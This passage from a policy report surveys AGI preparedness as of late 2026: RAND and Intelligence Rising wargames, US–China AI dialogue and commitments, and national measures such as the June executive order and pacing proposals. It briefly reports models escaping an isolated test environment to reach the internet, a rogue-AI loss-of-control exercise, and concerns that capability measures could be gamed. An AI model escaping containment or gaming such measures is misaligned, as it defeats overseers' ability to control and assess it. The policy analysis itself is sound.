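|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 in a standard run | A better understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | Rapid analysis of AI-enabled attacks, backup systems for infrastructure, and a plan for shutting down compromised machines |
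| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning; also monitoring of who is acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence work |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Government, business and civil society | Safety nets that can cope with rapid job losses |

Companies and voluntary groups could do some of this work themselves. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that even small firms using AI put a named executive in charge of it, keep a list of what they use it for, and make sure people can override it when the consequences are serious. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward developers for taking safety seriously, while employers and unions could plan for retraining. These recommendations draw on interviews and earlier research as well as five RAND exercises.

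### Intelligence Rising

In RAND's national security exercises, all the participants are on the American side. Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which players represent competing governments and AI companies, so one team's decisions affect what the others can do. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games that they and other facilitators ran between 2020 and 2024.

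They found that races made the simulated world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players negotiated agreements but struggled to make them robust. Governments also had difficulty aligning companies' interests with their own. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of AI development dramatically.

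These lessons fit the game theorists' argument that trust and detection determine whether restraint can last, but they don't independently confirm it, because a game's designers, like the theorists, choose the payoffs. If the rules make carelessness likely to cause disaster, players will learn that racing is dangerous. It is more informative that players still found cooperation hard to achieve after they understood the danger and could see that cooperating would help.

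Even that result comes from the facilitators' experience of the games rather than from a controlled comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators and players have biases, and that Westerners usually portrayed China.

### Few runs and no comparison group

Smith and colleagues defend exercises as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. They say that showing which policies work best would require many more runs of each scenario, and RAND has not tried to do this.

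Small numbers make it hard to generalize even about how players behave. Imagine that 60 percent of all comparable groups would ask for a particular capability. The chance that four groups out of four would ask for it is

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent, so unanimous groups in Robot Insurgency could still give a misleading impression. With ten groups, as in Viral Uplift, the chance is only 0.6 percent. The number of groups matters more here than the number of people, because players in the same room influence one another. One persuasive former official can change the advice of a dozen people.

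The players are also not a random sample of those who would handle a real crisis. RAND looked for officials whose work involved AI or national security and followed up recommendations from AI policy experts, so people who already took AGI seriously were more likely to attend. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one had government experience. That group's behaviour is poor evidence of what a real Principals Committee would do.

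A comparison group would help explain the main finding from Two Moonshots. Players who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage recommended more forceful action, and Predd and colleagues conclude that the belief motivated the advice. But people who already favour a hard line on China may instead find it convenient to believe that the lead would last. RAND could randomly give half the groups an intelligence assessment that the winner would stay ahead for decades, and the other half an assessment that rivals would catch up within six months. If the groups told that the lead would last consistently recommended more forceful action, the belief would be the likely cause. RAND did change Robot Insurgency slightly between runs, but the changes were meant to sharpen the discussion, and they make the runs slightly harder to compare.

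### Whose China?

The RAND and Intelligence Rising exercises both rely on guesses about how China would behave. In Two Moonshots, the opening briefing includes China's decision to race towards AGI, although analysts outside the game disagree about whether China is doing so. Players then have to guess how China would respond to sabotage or an offer of talks, and nobody in the room can correct them with authority. In Intelligence Rising, the Western players who portray China can at least surprise the other teams, but they may be acting on Western expectations of China.

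The exercises are therefore better evidence of American thinking than of how a crisis between the United States and China would unfold. Players who know China well would improve them. A reversed version, in which Chinese participants received reports of a $200 billion American programme, would reveal more. If they also split between those who wanted to race and those who wanted an understanding, each government would learn that the other had people worth talking to. However, Chinese officials might not speak frankly in such a setting, and some Americans would not either.

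Language models could play the missing roles and repeat a game thousands of times at little cost. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues against relying on such games for policy or crisis response until there is an auditable case that they are safe to use. When a language model runs an open-ended game, it may determine both what a player attempts and whether the attempt succeeds. Thousands of runs could then all repeat the same mistaken assumption about China. Matlin thinks these games are useful today for finding faults in the AI systems themselves.

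### When the exercise becomes the evidence

*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that leading AI developers were also running Pentagon-style wargames. According to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies expect a major attack within six to 12 months and are hurrying to brief members of Congress. They think it will probably be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

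Lawson objects that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for 30 years. Experts imagine a catastrophe, and journalists then treat the scenario and serious people's concern about it as evidence that it is coming. A company that sells AI or wants particular rules may also benefit from choosing which disaster legislators imagine.

This is a good reason not to cite an exercise as proof of a threat. Players in Robot Insurgency discussed rogue AI because RAND had chosen to explore loss of control. But the current warnings could still be right after 30 years of premature ones, since attackers now have better tools. Evidence for or against them has to come from elsewhere, such as the British and American governments' tests of how well AI models can break into computer networks.

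### What a single run can reveal

A small sample matters much less when the aim is to find gaps in a government's preparations. If a dozen experienced people cannot work out who has the authority to shut down a fleet of self-driving cars, one exercise is enough reason to ask the government's lawyers, even if the attack in the exercise never happens.

Players can be mistaken about what is missing. A legal power may exist that nobody in the room has heard of, or an agency may have a secret capability. Players may also assume there is a working plan when the only one is an old document with the wrong telephone numbers. Officials should therefore check whether the capabilities listed as missing really are missing before they spend money on them.

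Some gaps in players' understanding are easy to check for. To deal with the confusion over AGI in Two Moonshots, for example, a facilitator could ask players, before anyone recommends a response, to write down what they think the company's system can do and how soon a rival could match it. If their answers differ widely, the group needs a better technical briefing before it debates policy. A national security adviser could do the same at the start of a real meeting.

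## What states have agreed so far

Diplomacy is better evidence of what governments will accept than crisis exercises, where people give advice with nothing at stake. Since 2023, governments have agreed to study AI and discuss its risks, and the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about serious incidents. The two countries have not agreed to limit AI's capabilities or how fast anyone may develop it.

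### Summits, a treaty and an appeal

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was about safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would not accept. Ministers also issued a statement there, which China did not sign. France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and made investment a large part of it. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on development and access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. The number of signatories has roughly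 tripled since Bletchley Park, but the dangers of AI are now a much smaller part of the agreements.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China took no part in the negotiations. Parties to the treaty must make sure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, the treaty does not cover national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, so a government could build AGI in a military programme without breaking the treaty.

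In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI too dangerous to allow anywhere. With less than a month left, the United States and China have published no such red lines.

### The United Nations and China's alternative

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments first held in Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose obligations on states. Even so, the United States and one other country voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour.

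China presents itself as a supporter of the UN process, and in July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A year later, at its annual AI conference there, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this success had frightened Washington into seeking talks. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the Trump administration had its own reasons to talk, including fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

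### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI risks, but announced no second round. New talks began in 2026 as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry later called that round the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

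President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of what the leaders had agreed in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Point | White House wording | Chinese wording |
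|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions match closely, which is good evidence that officials negotiated the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

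The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, including customer-service chatbots. The name of the dialogue therefore does not mean that the two governments plan to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. If a treaty limited "super intelligence" and one side thought the limit applied to all AI while the other thought it applied only to systems not yet built, they could accuse each other of cheating within weeks of signing.

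Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Each government could still decide for itself which incidents those were. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers and the company stopped it within an hour, Beijing might consider the matter closed and not report it, and Washington might see that silence as proof of an attack.

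The Chinese account also records that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is more specific than anything in the September texts. It would also require more of the United States than of China in one respect, because outsiders can already test the leading Chinese open-weight models, while the best American models are closed.

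It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 17 November the talks were still due, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government could count it as the promised round. There is no known announcement of a separate session between officials, or any published result from one.

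Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ far more than those of September.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It attributes no remark about AI to Trump. The only step it reports both sides agreeing to is an "action plan" for stable relations in general.

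BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish these guardrails, which it did not explain, and to maintain a trade truce that expires in January. But a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggested that whether the truce continues would depend on a later meeting. If BigGo Finance overstated the agreement on trade, it may have overstated the one on AI too, so the phrase "minimum guardrails" is best treated as unconfirmed.

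Bessent made the most important claim on American television the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one requiring that people be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other that they be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". Xinhua's account contains neither version. If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, the second version allows it and the first probably does not.

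A better-documented precedent dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both governments put that commitment in writing, and it covers a single decision, which leaves little room to dispute its meaning. If Bessent's account is right, the two governments extended the principle to a much wider range of weapons in Shenzhen, but they have not yet published any wording that both accept.

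### Chips in the same weeks

The United States both tightened and loosened its chip policy during 2026. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, it had eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended until November its restrictions on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

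The United States tightened its controls again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's new rule restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The leaders were conspicuously friendly in public but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

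The same day, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the competition. He argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

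Chips are probably the strongest incentive the United States could offer China to accept limits on AI, and Belfield's proposed agency would use them that way. The two sides gave up that bargain for now when they kept chips out of the AI talks in September. Keeping the subjects separate may also have protected the talks. Xi met Trump three days after the new rule and still called for closer coordination on AI safety, which he might not have done if chips and AI had been negotiated together.

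The offer may be losing value. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought those were many years behind. Threatening to withhold a chip has little effect if the buyer doesn't want it. Remote access gives more leverage, given how much Moonshot expects to slow down without it.

### Grading the commitments

Four questions help to show whether a promise restrains a government. Is there a written text that every party accepts? Is the promise specific enough for an outsider to recognize a breach? Could the other side find out about a breach? Would a government that broke the promise lose anything?

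| Commitment | Written? | Specific? | Checkable? | Costly to break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | Yes | Partly | Partly, through members' own reports | A little, since it is binding but has no penalties |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes, on members, meetings and reports | Yes | No |
| People decide on nuclear use (2024) | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Hardly, because nobody could prove a breach in advance |
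| US–China dialogue | Yes | Partly, with a month but no agenda | Yes, by both governments | No |
| US–China incident channel | Yes | No | Only after an incident comes to light | Only in a crisis |
| Military crisis memorandum | Only a promise to write one | No | Yes, once both sides sign | No |
| People involved in military decisions | No, only Bessent's spoken account | No | No | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No | No | No | No |

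These grades are judgements, but no plausible regrading would give any commitment a clear yes on all four questions. The commitments that score best are procedural, such as holding a meeting or appointing a panel. Those that would restrict what a government does with AI are vague, unwritten or nearly impossible to check.

The questions also depend on one another. Nobody can penalize a government for a breach without detecting it, and detecting it requires a promise with a definite meaning. Clearer wording therefore has to come before inspections or penalties, and it is also the easiest improvement to make.

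### Channels before limits, or talk without restraint

On an optimistic reading, the United States and China are taking steps in a sensible order, with communication before limits. The September summit brought no breakthrough, but analysts thought its new working groups could stop disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also puts secure lines of communication near the start of its path and limits near the end.

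In a crisis like the unexplained cyberattack in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Chinese officials could use a working channel to tell American officials within minutes that China's own power stations were failing too. That would not prove China's innocence, but American officials could check the claim and might delay retaliation while they did.

The cold war offers some support for setting up communication channels before agreeing on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. But the same nine-year gap, counted from 2026, would put the first limits on AI in 2035, eight years after the AI Futures Project's forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher.

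Sceptics can point out that a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The American administration has also ruled out much of what the optimists hope for. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

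Friendly statements are weak evidence that a state will hold back. Even in an assurance game, a state that intends to race gains by persuading its rival not to, because racing alone gives it a better outcome than racing against a rival (2 rather than 1 in the earlier example). It will therefore make the same promises as a state that means to keep them. To tell the two apart, a rival needs to see a state do something that a racing state would be unwilling to do, such as delaying a large training run or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Neither government has publicly offered to take such a step.

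Nothing in the record shows either country slowing its AI development for the sake of an agreement, so the sceptics are right about the limits of the dialogue. But the optimists have a good case for the channel, which could prevent a war even if the two countries keep racing to develop AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then their officials could define what counts as an incident, name the offices that will answer an alert and publish one agreed sentence on military AI. These steps are a fair test of whether the dialogue can lead to action, because neither country would fall behind in AI by taking them.

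## How far national governments have prepared

A government can prepare for AGI without waiting for its rivals to agree to anything. Preparation has four parts:

- Officials know what developers have built and how quickly it is improving.
- The law lets them act on what they know, for instance by delaying the release of a dangerous model.
- Agencies have plans for incidents and have practised them.
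- People who lose their jobs have an income and a way to retrain, and public services keep running.

Strength in one part of a government's preparation does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a regulator with the power to ban dangerous models can do little if it cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

### Measures that pay off in slow and fast futures

The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, argued in a May 2026 briefing paper that policymakers need to prepare for AGI more than they need to predict it. The council recommends scenario planning and no-regrets actions, which would be worthwhile in every plausible future.

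Suppose an office that collects reports of AI incidents costs $10 million. It would prevent $15 million of damage if AI progressed slowly and $500 million if it progressed fast, so it is worth having either way. Now suppose an emergency reserve of computers costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, but only if AI progressed fast. The reserve is worth having only if the chance of fast progress is above 10 percent.

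Three popular candidates for no-regrets actions do not pass this test equally well.

| Measure | If progress is slow | If progress is fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report incidents to the government | Officials learn which faults keep recurring | Officials get early warning of loss of control | Companies may hide incidents if they expect punishment |
| The government builds its own capacity to test models | Agencies buy better AI and can check companies' claims | Officials can recognize a dangerous model | Testers need access and enough time |
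| Developers protect their models from theft | Companies keep valuable trade secrets | Rivals and criminals cannot steal the most dangerous systems | The strongest protection is expensive and slows research |

Incident reporting passes most easily, because serious incidents are already happening. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorized access to the internet.

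Testing capacity also passes, but a government that hires good testers may still give them too little time. A testing body that gets access to a model a month before release would not have time to repeat METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic.

Some security measures, such as vetting staff and limiting who can copy a model, are worthwhile however AI develops. Keeping out the best-resourced foreign intelligence services costs far more, and if progress is slow, open-weight models may soon match the model a company was protecting. Investing in the highest level of security is therefore a bet on fast progress, though it may be a good one.

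### Two assessments of the United States

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, called the status quo "insufficient." It found that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise, and it expected them to share less with the government as the drawbacks of openness grew. Hours after taking office in January 2025, President Trump had rescinded an order by President Biden that required frontier developers to share safety test results (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026).

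CNAS wanted the government to build three capacities: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness for incidents. It recommended making CAISI, the civilian testing body, the lead agency on AI risks and funding it adequately. It also wanted officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. Finally, it recommended protecting whistleblowers, holding regular crisis exercises with companies, and conducting a review after each incident.

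The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives at the US Capitol in September 2025. It concludes that the US government had not yet developed robust contingency plans for future AI systems, and that its efforts were fragmented and aimed mostly at today's technology. Participants doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI would work, because private companies lead the field and much of the research is open. They discussed a coordination centre, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would bring together intelligence and planning across the government without directing AI development.

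The federation calls any step "no-regrets" if it does not require a confident forecast, which is a looser standard than the test above. Its examples include plans for a loss of control, which are better described as inexpensive precautions because they might never be needed if progress slowed.

Both sets of recommendations concentrate on security. Neither includes help for people who lose their jobs, although players in RAND's economic exercises doubted that existing support would be enough.

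### The June order and what it leaves out

The US government's main response was the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Just Security reported that Trump withdrew a draft in May, hours before a signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their competition with China.

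Under the signed order, agencies create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government.

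The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. It required federal agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, with most of this work due within 30 days. The clearinghouse opened in mid-July, about two weeks late.

As preparation for AGI, the order has two large gaps. It defines dangerous models by their hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model for being able to help design a virus or automate AI research. The 30-day period also applies only when a company plans a release. A company that kept its best model for internal research would not trigger it, even though AI that speeds up AI research may be most dangerous while it is used only internally.

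The order also departs from the CNAS plan, which called for a civilian agency to be in charge. It gives the key decision to an intelligence agency and keeps the test secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

### How a voluntary system became hard to refuse

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company that offers a model to the public cannot easily tell which users are foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Both were available again on 1 July.

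On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

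The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and that Congress never explicitly authorized such control. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The center is progressive and opposes Trump on much else. The Foundation for American Innovation is on the other side of American politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the order had created involuntary pre-approval in practice.

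Critics object to these restrictions for different reasons. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Like Anthropic, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it calls this system arbitrary because officials acted after the release and without clear rules. Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal fight over military use of the company's models, which makes it harder to tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing an opponent.

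The withdrawal showed that the government can remove a model from the market within days. That is a form of preparedness, but companies cannot plan around this power because nobody has published its limits. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

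### The October task force

At the end of September, the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that amounts to self-policing. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

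The task force resembles the coordination centre discussed at the Capitol, but its first stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). By mid-October the task force had started work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Participants at the Capitol had wanted nearly the opposite tone, with channels that let companies report problems without fearing an unclear or punitive response.

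| American measure | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|
| Agencies strengthen their cyber defences | Yes, for federal agencies |
| Developers give early access to models | No, though refusing may be risky |
| Developers obey export controls on a model | Yes, once the Commerce Department imposes them |
| Companies keep the September accord | No |
| Developers report incidents to the task force | The task force demands it, but has announced no legal penalty |

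### Europe has legal powers but no plan

Negele and colleagues assess Europe's preparedness and find serious weaknesses in how well its governments understand frontier AI, what they have to bargain with, and how coherent and well funded their strategies are.

The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position than its American and British counterparts because the law lets it gather information from frontier developers and regulate them. But its starting budget was €46 million, less than half the UK AI Security Institute's roughly €113 million, and its hiring rules slow the recruitment of technical staff. European start-ups attract only 6 percent of the world's venture funding for AI. Defence, intelligence and much critical infrastructure remain national responsibilities, so in an AI emergency the EU would depend on national governments that have no clear way of acting together.

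Negele and colleagues propose that the president of the European Commission appoint someone with high political standing and technical credibility to write an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can gain economically, stay sovereign, prepare its societies for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. Negele and colleagues want it finished within about six months and presented to Europe's heads of government.

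The argument for commissioning a report, even though the problem is urgent, is that Europe could waste a great deal of money on the wrong investments, and that 27 governments need shared assumptions before they can divide the work. If the Commission had accepted the proposal when it appeared in December 2025, the report could have been ready by the summer of 2026. There is no known announcement that the Commission has commissioned it. Yet in 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, recalled that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

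Germany's National Security Council has decided to create an AI security institute, but LawAI reports that its scope is unsettled. The decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, although a senior official has indicated that the scope could become broader.

### Britain knows more than it controls

Britain has the strongest public institutions in Europe for understanding frontier AI. It exempted its AI Security Institute from many civil service rules on hiring and pay, and the institute assembled a team of leading researchers within three months of its creation in 2023. One of the institute's teams tracks warning signs and briefs senior decision-makers. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people work on AI policy and awareness across the institute and its parent department. The foreign office, the defence ministry and the Cabinet Office also have AI units, and the government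 has published its scenarios for 2030.

Much of this knowledge depends on American companies, which give the institute wide access to their models. One open question about Washington's unpublished framework, according to Conner, is whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's experts could lose access to the systems they are meant to study. A Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million is supposed to reduce this dependence, but a single frontier developer can spend far more than that.

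### China's emphasis on using AI

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. It wants an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries, so most of the targeted gain would come from using AI rather than selling it. Its "AI Plus" strategy spreads the technology through manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Participants in the federation's meeting thought cheap, widely used AI could matter more to a country's competitiveness than having the best model first.

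This is useful preparation if AI advances slowly, because the country that uses AI in the most factories and clinics would then gain the most. If AI advances quickly, companies used to working with it could adopt better systems sooner, but more workers could lose their jobs at once and more services would fail if the AI failed.

China's Politburo has discussed AGI, and the state funds AI laboratories, domestic chips and large data centres, but this shows little about whether Chinese officials could stop a dangerous model. The participants at the Capitol were working from public information and stressed how little outsiders can see of China's internal debates. The lack of visible Chinese emergency plans is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

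### Proposals to slow development at home

Several American proposals made since July would slow AI development rather than only prepare for it to speed up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

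OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

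| Proposal | Trigger | Enforcer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None yet, since it asks for tools to use later | Governments, through an international effort | The tools slow nobody until governments agree to use them |
| Amodei's legislation | A much stronger model is ready to help build its successor, or training looks too risky | The US government | It could entrench the leading companies, and foreign rivals would not have to wait |
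| OpenAI's evolving limits | AI reaches an agreed margin above human ability | The developers, by agreement | Developers could game the measure or refuse to join |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits | The US government, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | It could outlaw existing AI, while foreign rivals continued |

The AI Futures Project has also published a proposal, *How to Pace the US Frontier*. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, would introduce American rules before seeking a deal, although China might then decline to match them.

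David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor could, and its staff would know the rules better than most officials. But a waiting period hurts the leading developer most, because it has the most to gain from using a stronger model immediately. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by having people outside the companies set the thresholds.

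OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring AI by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that developers would turn more to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Each company stands to benefit from a measure that suits its own methods, so neither should choose the measure alone.

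Fear of foreign rivals is the harder objection to answer. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two-thirds to nearly all of the American lead of about three months. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of a released model, a practice called distillation, so the real loss could be smaller if the company kept its new model private during the wait and larger if it released it. Repeated waits would be much easier to defend if China accepted them too, which is one reason the employees asked for an international effort.

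The same objection applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development altogether. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's list of precursor traits already describes existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would target the stage at which a lead could grow fastest, but it would need to define such AI carefully, since AI already writes much of the code at leading companies.

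### Judging governments that keep secrets

Think tanks can count laws, budgets and staff, but they cannot count secret plans. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Pentagon has a plan for a rogue AI, and a 70 percent chance that outsiders would see no trace of it if it existed. After searching and finding nothing, the analyst should still put the chance of a plan at

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

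or 41 percent. The search has revealed very little. If the analyst were looking for a new unemployment scheme, which outsiders would have perhaps a 1 percent chance of missing, the same search would lower the probability from 50 to about 1 percent.

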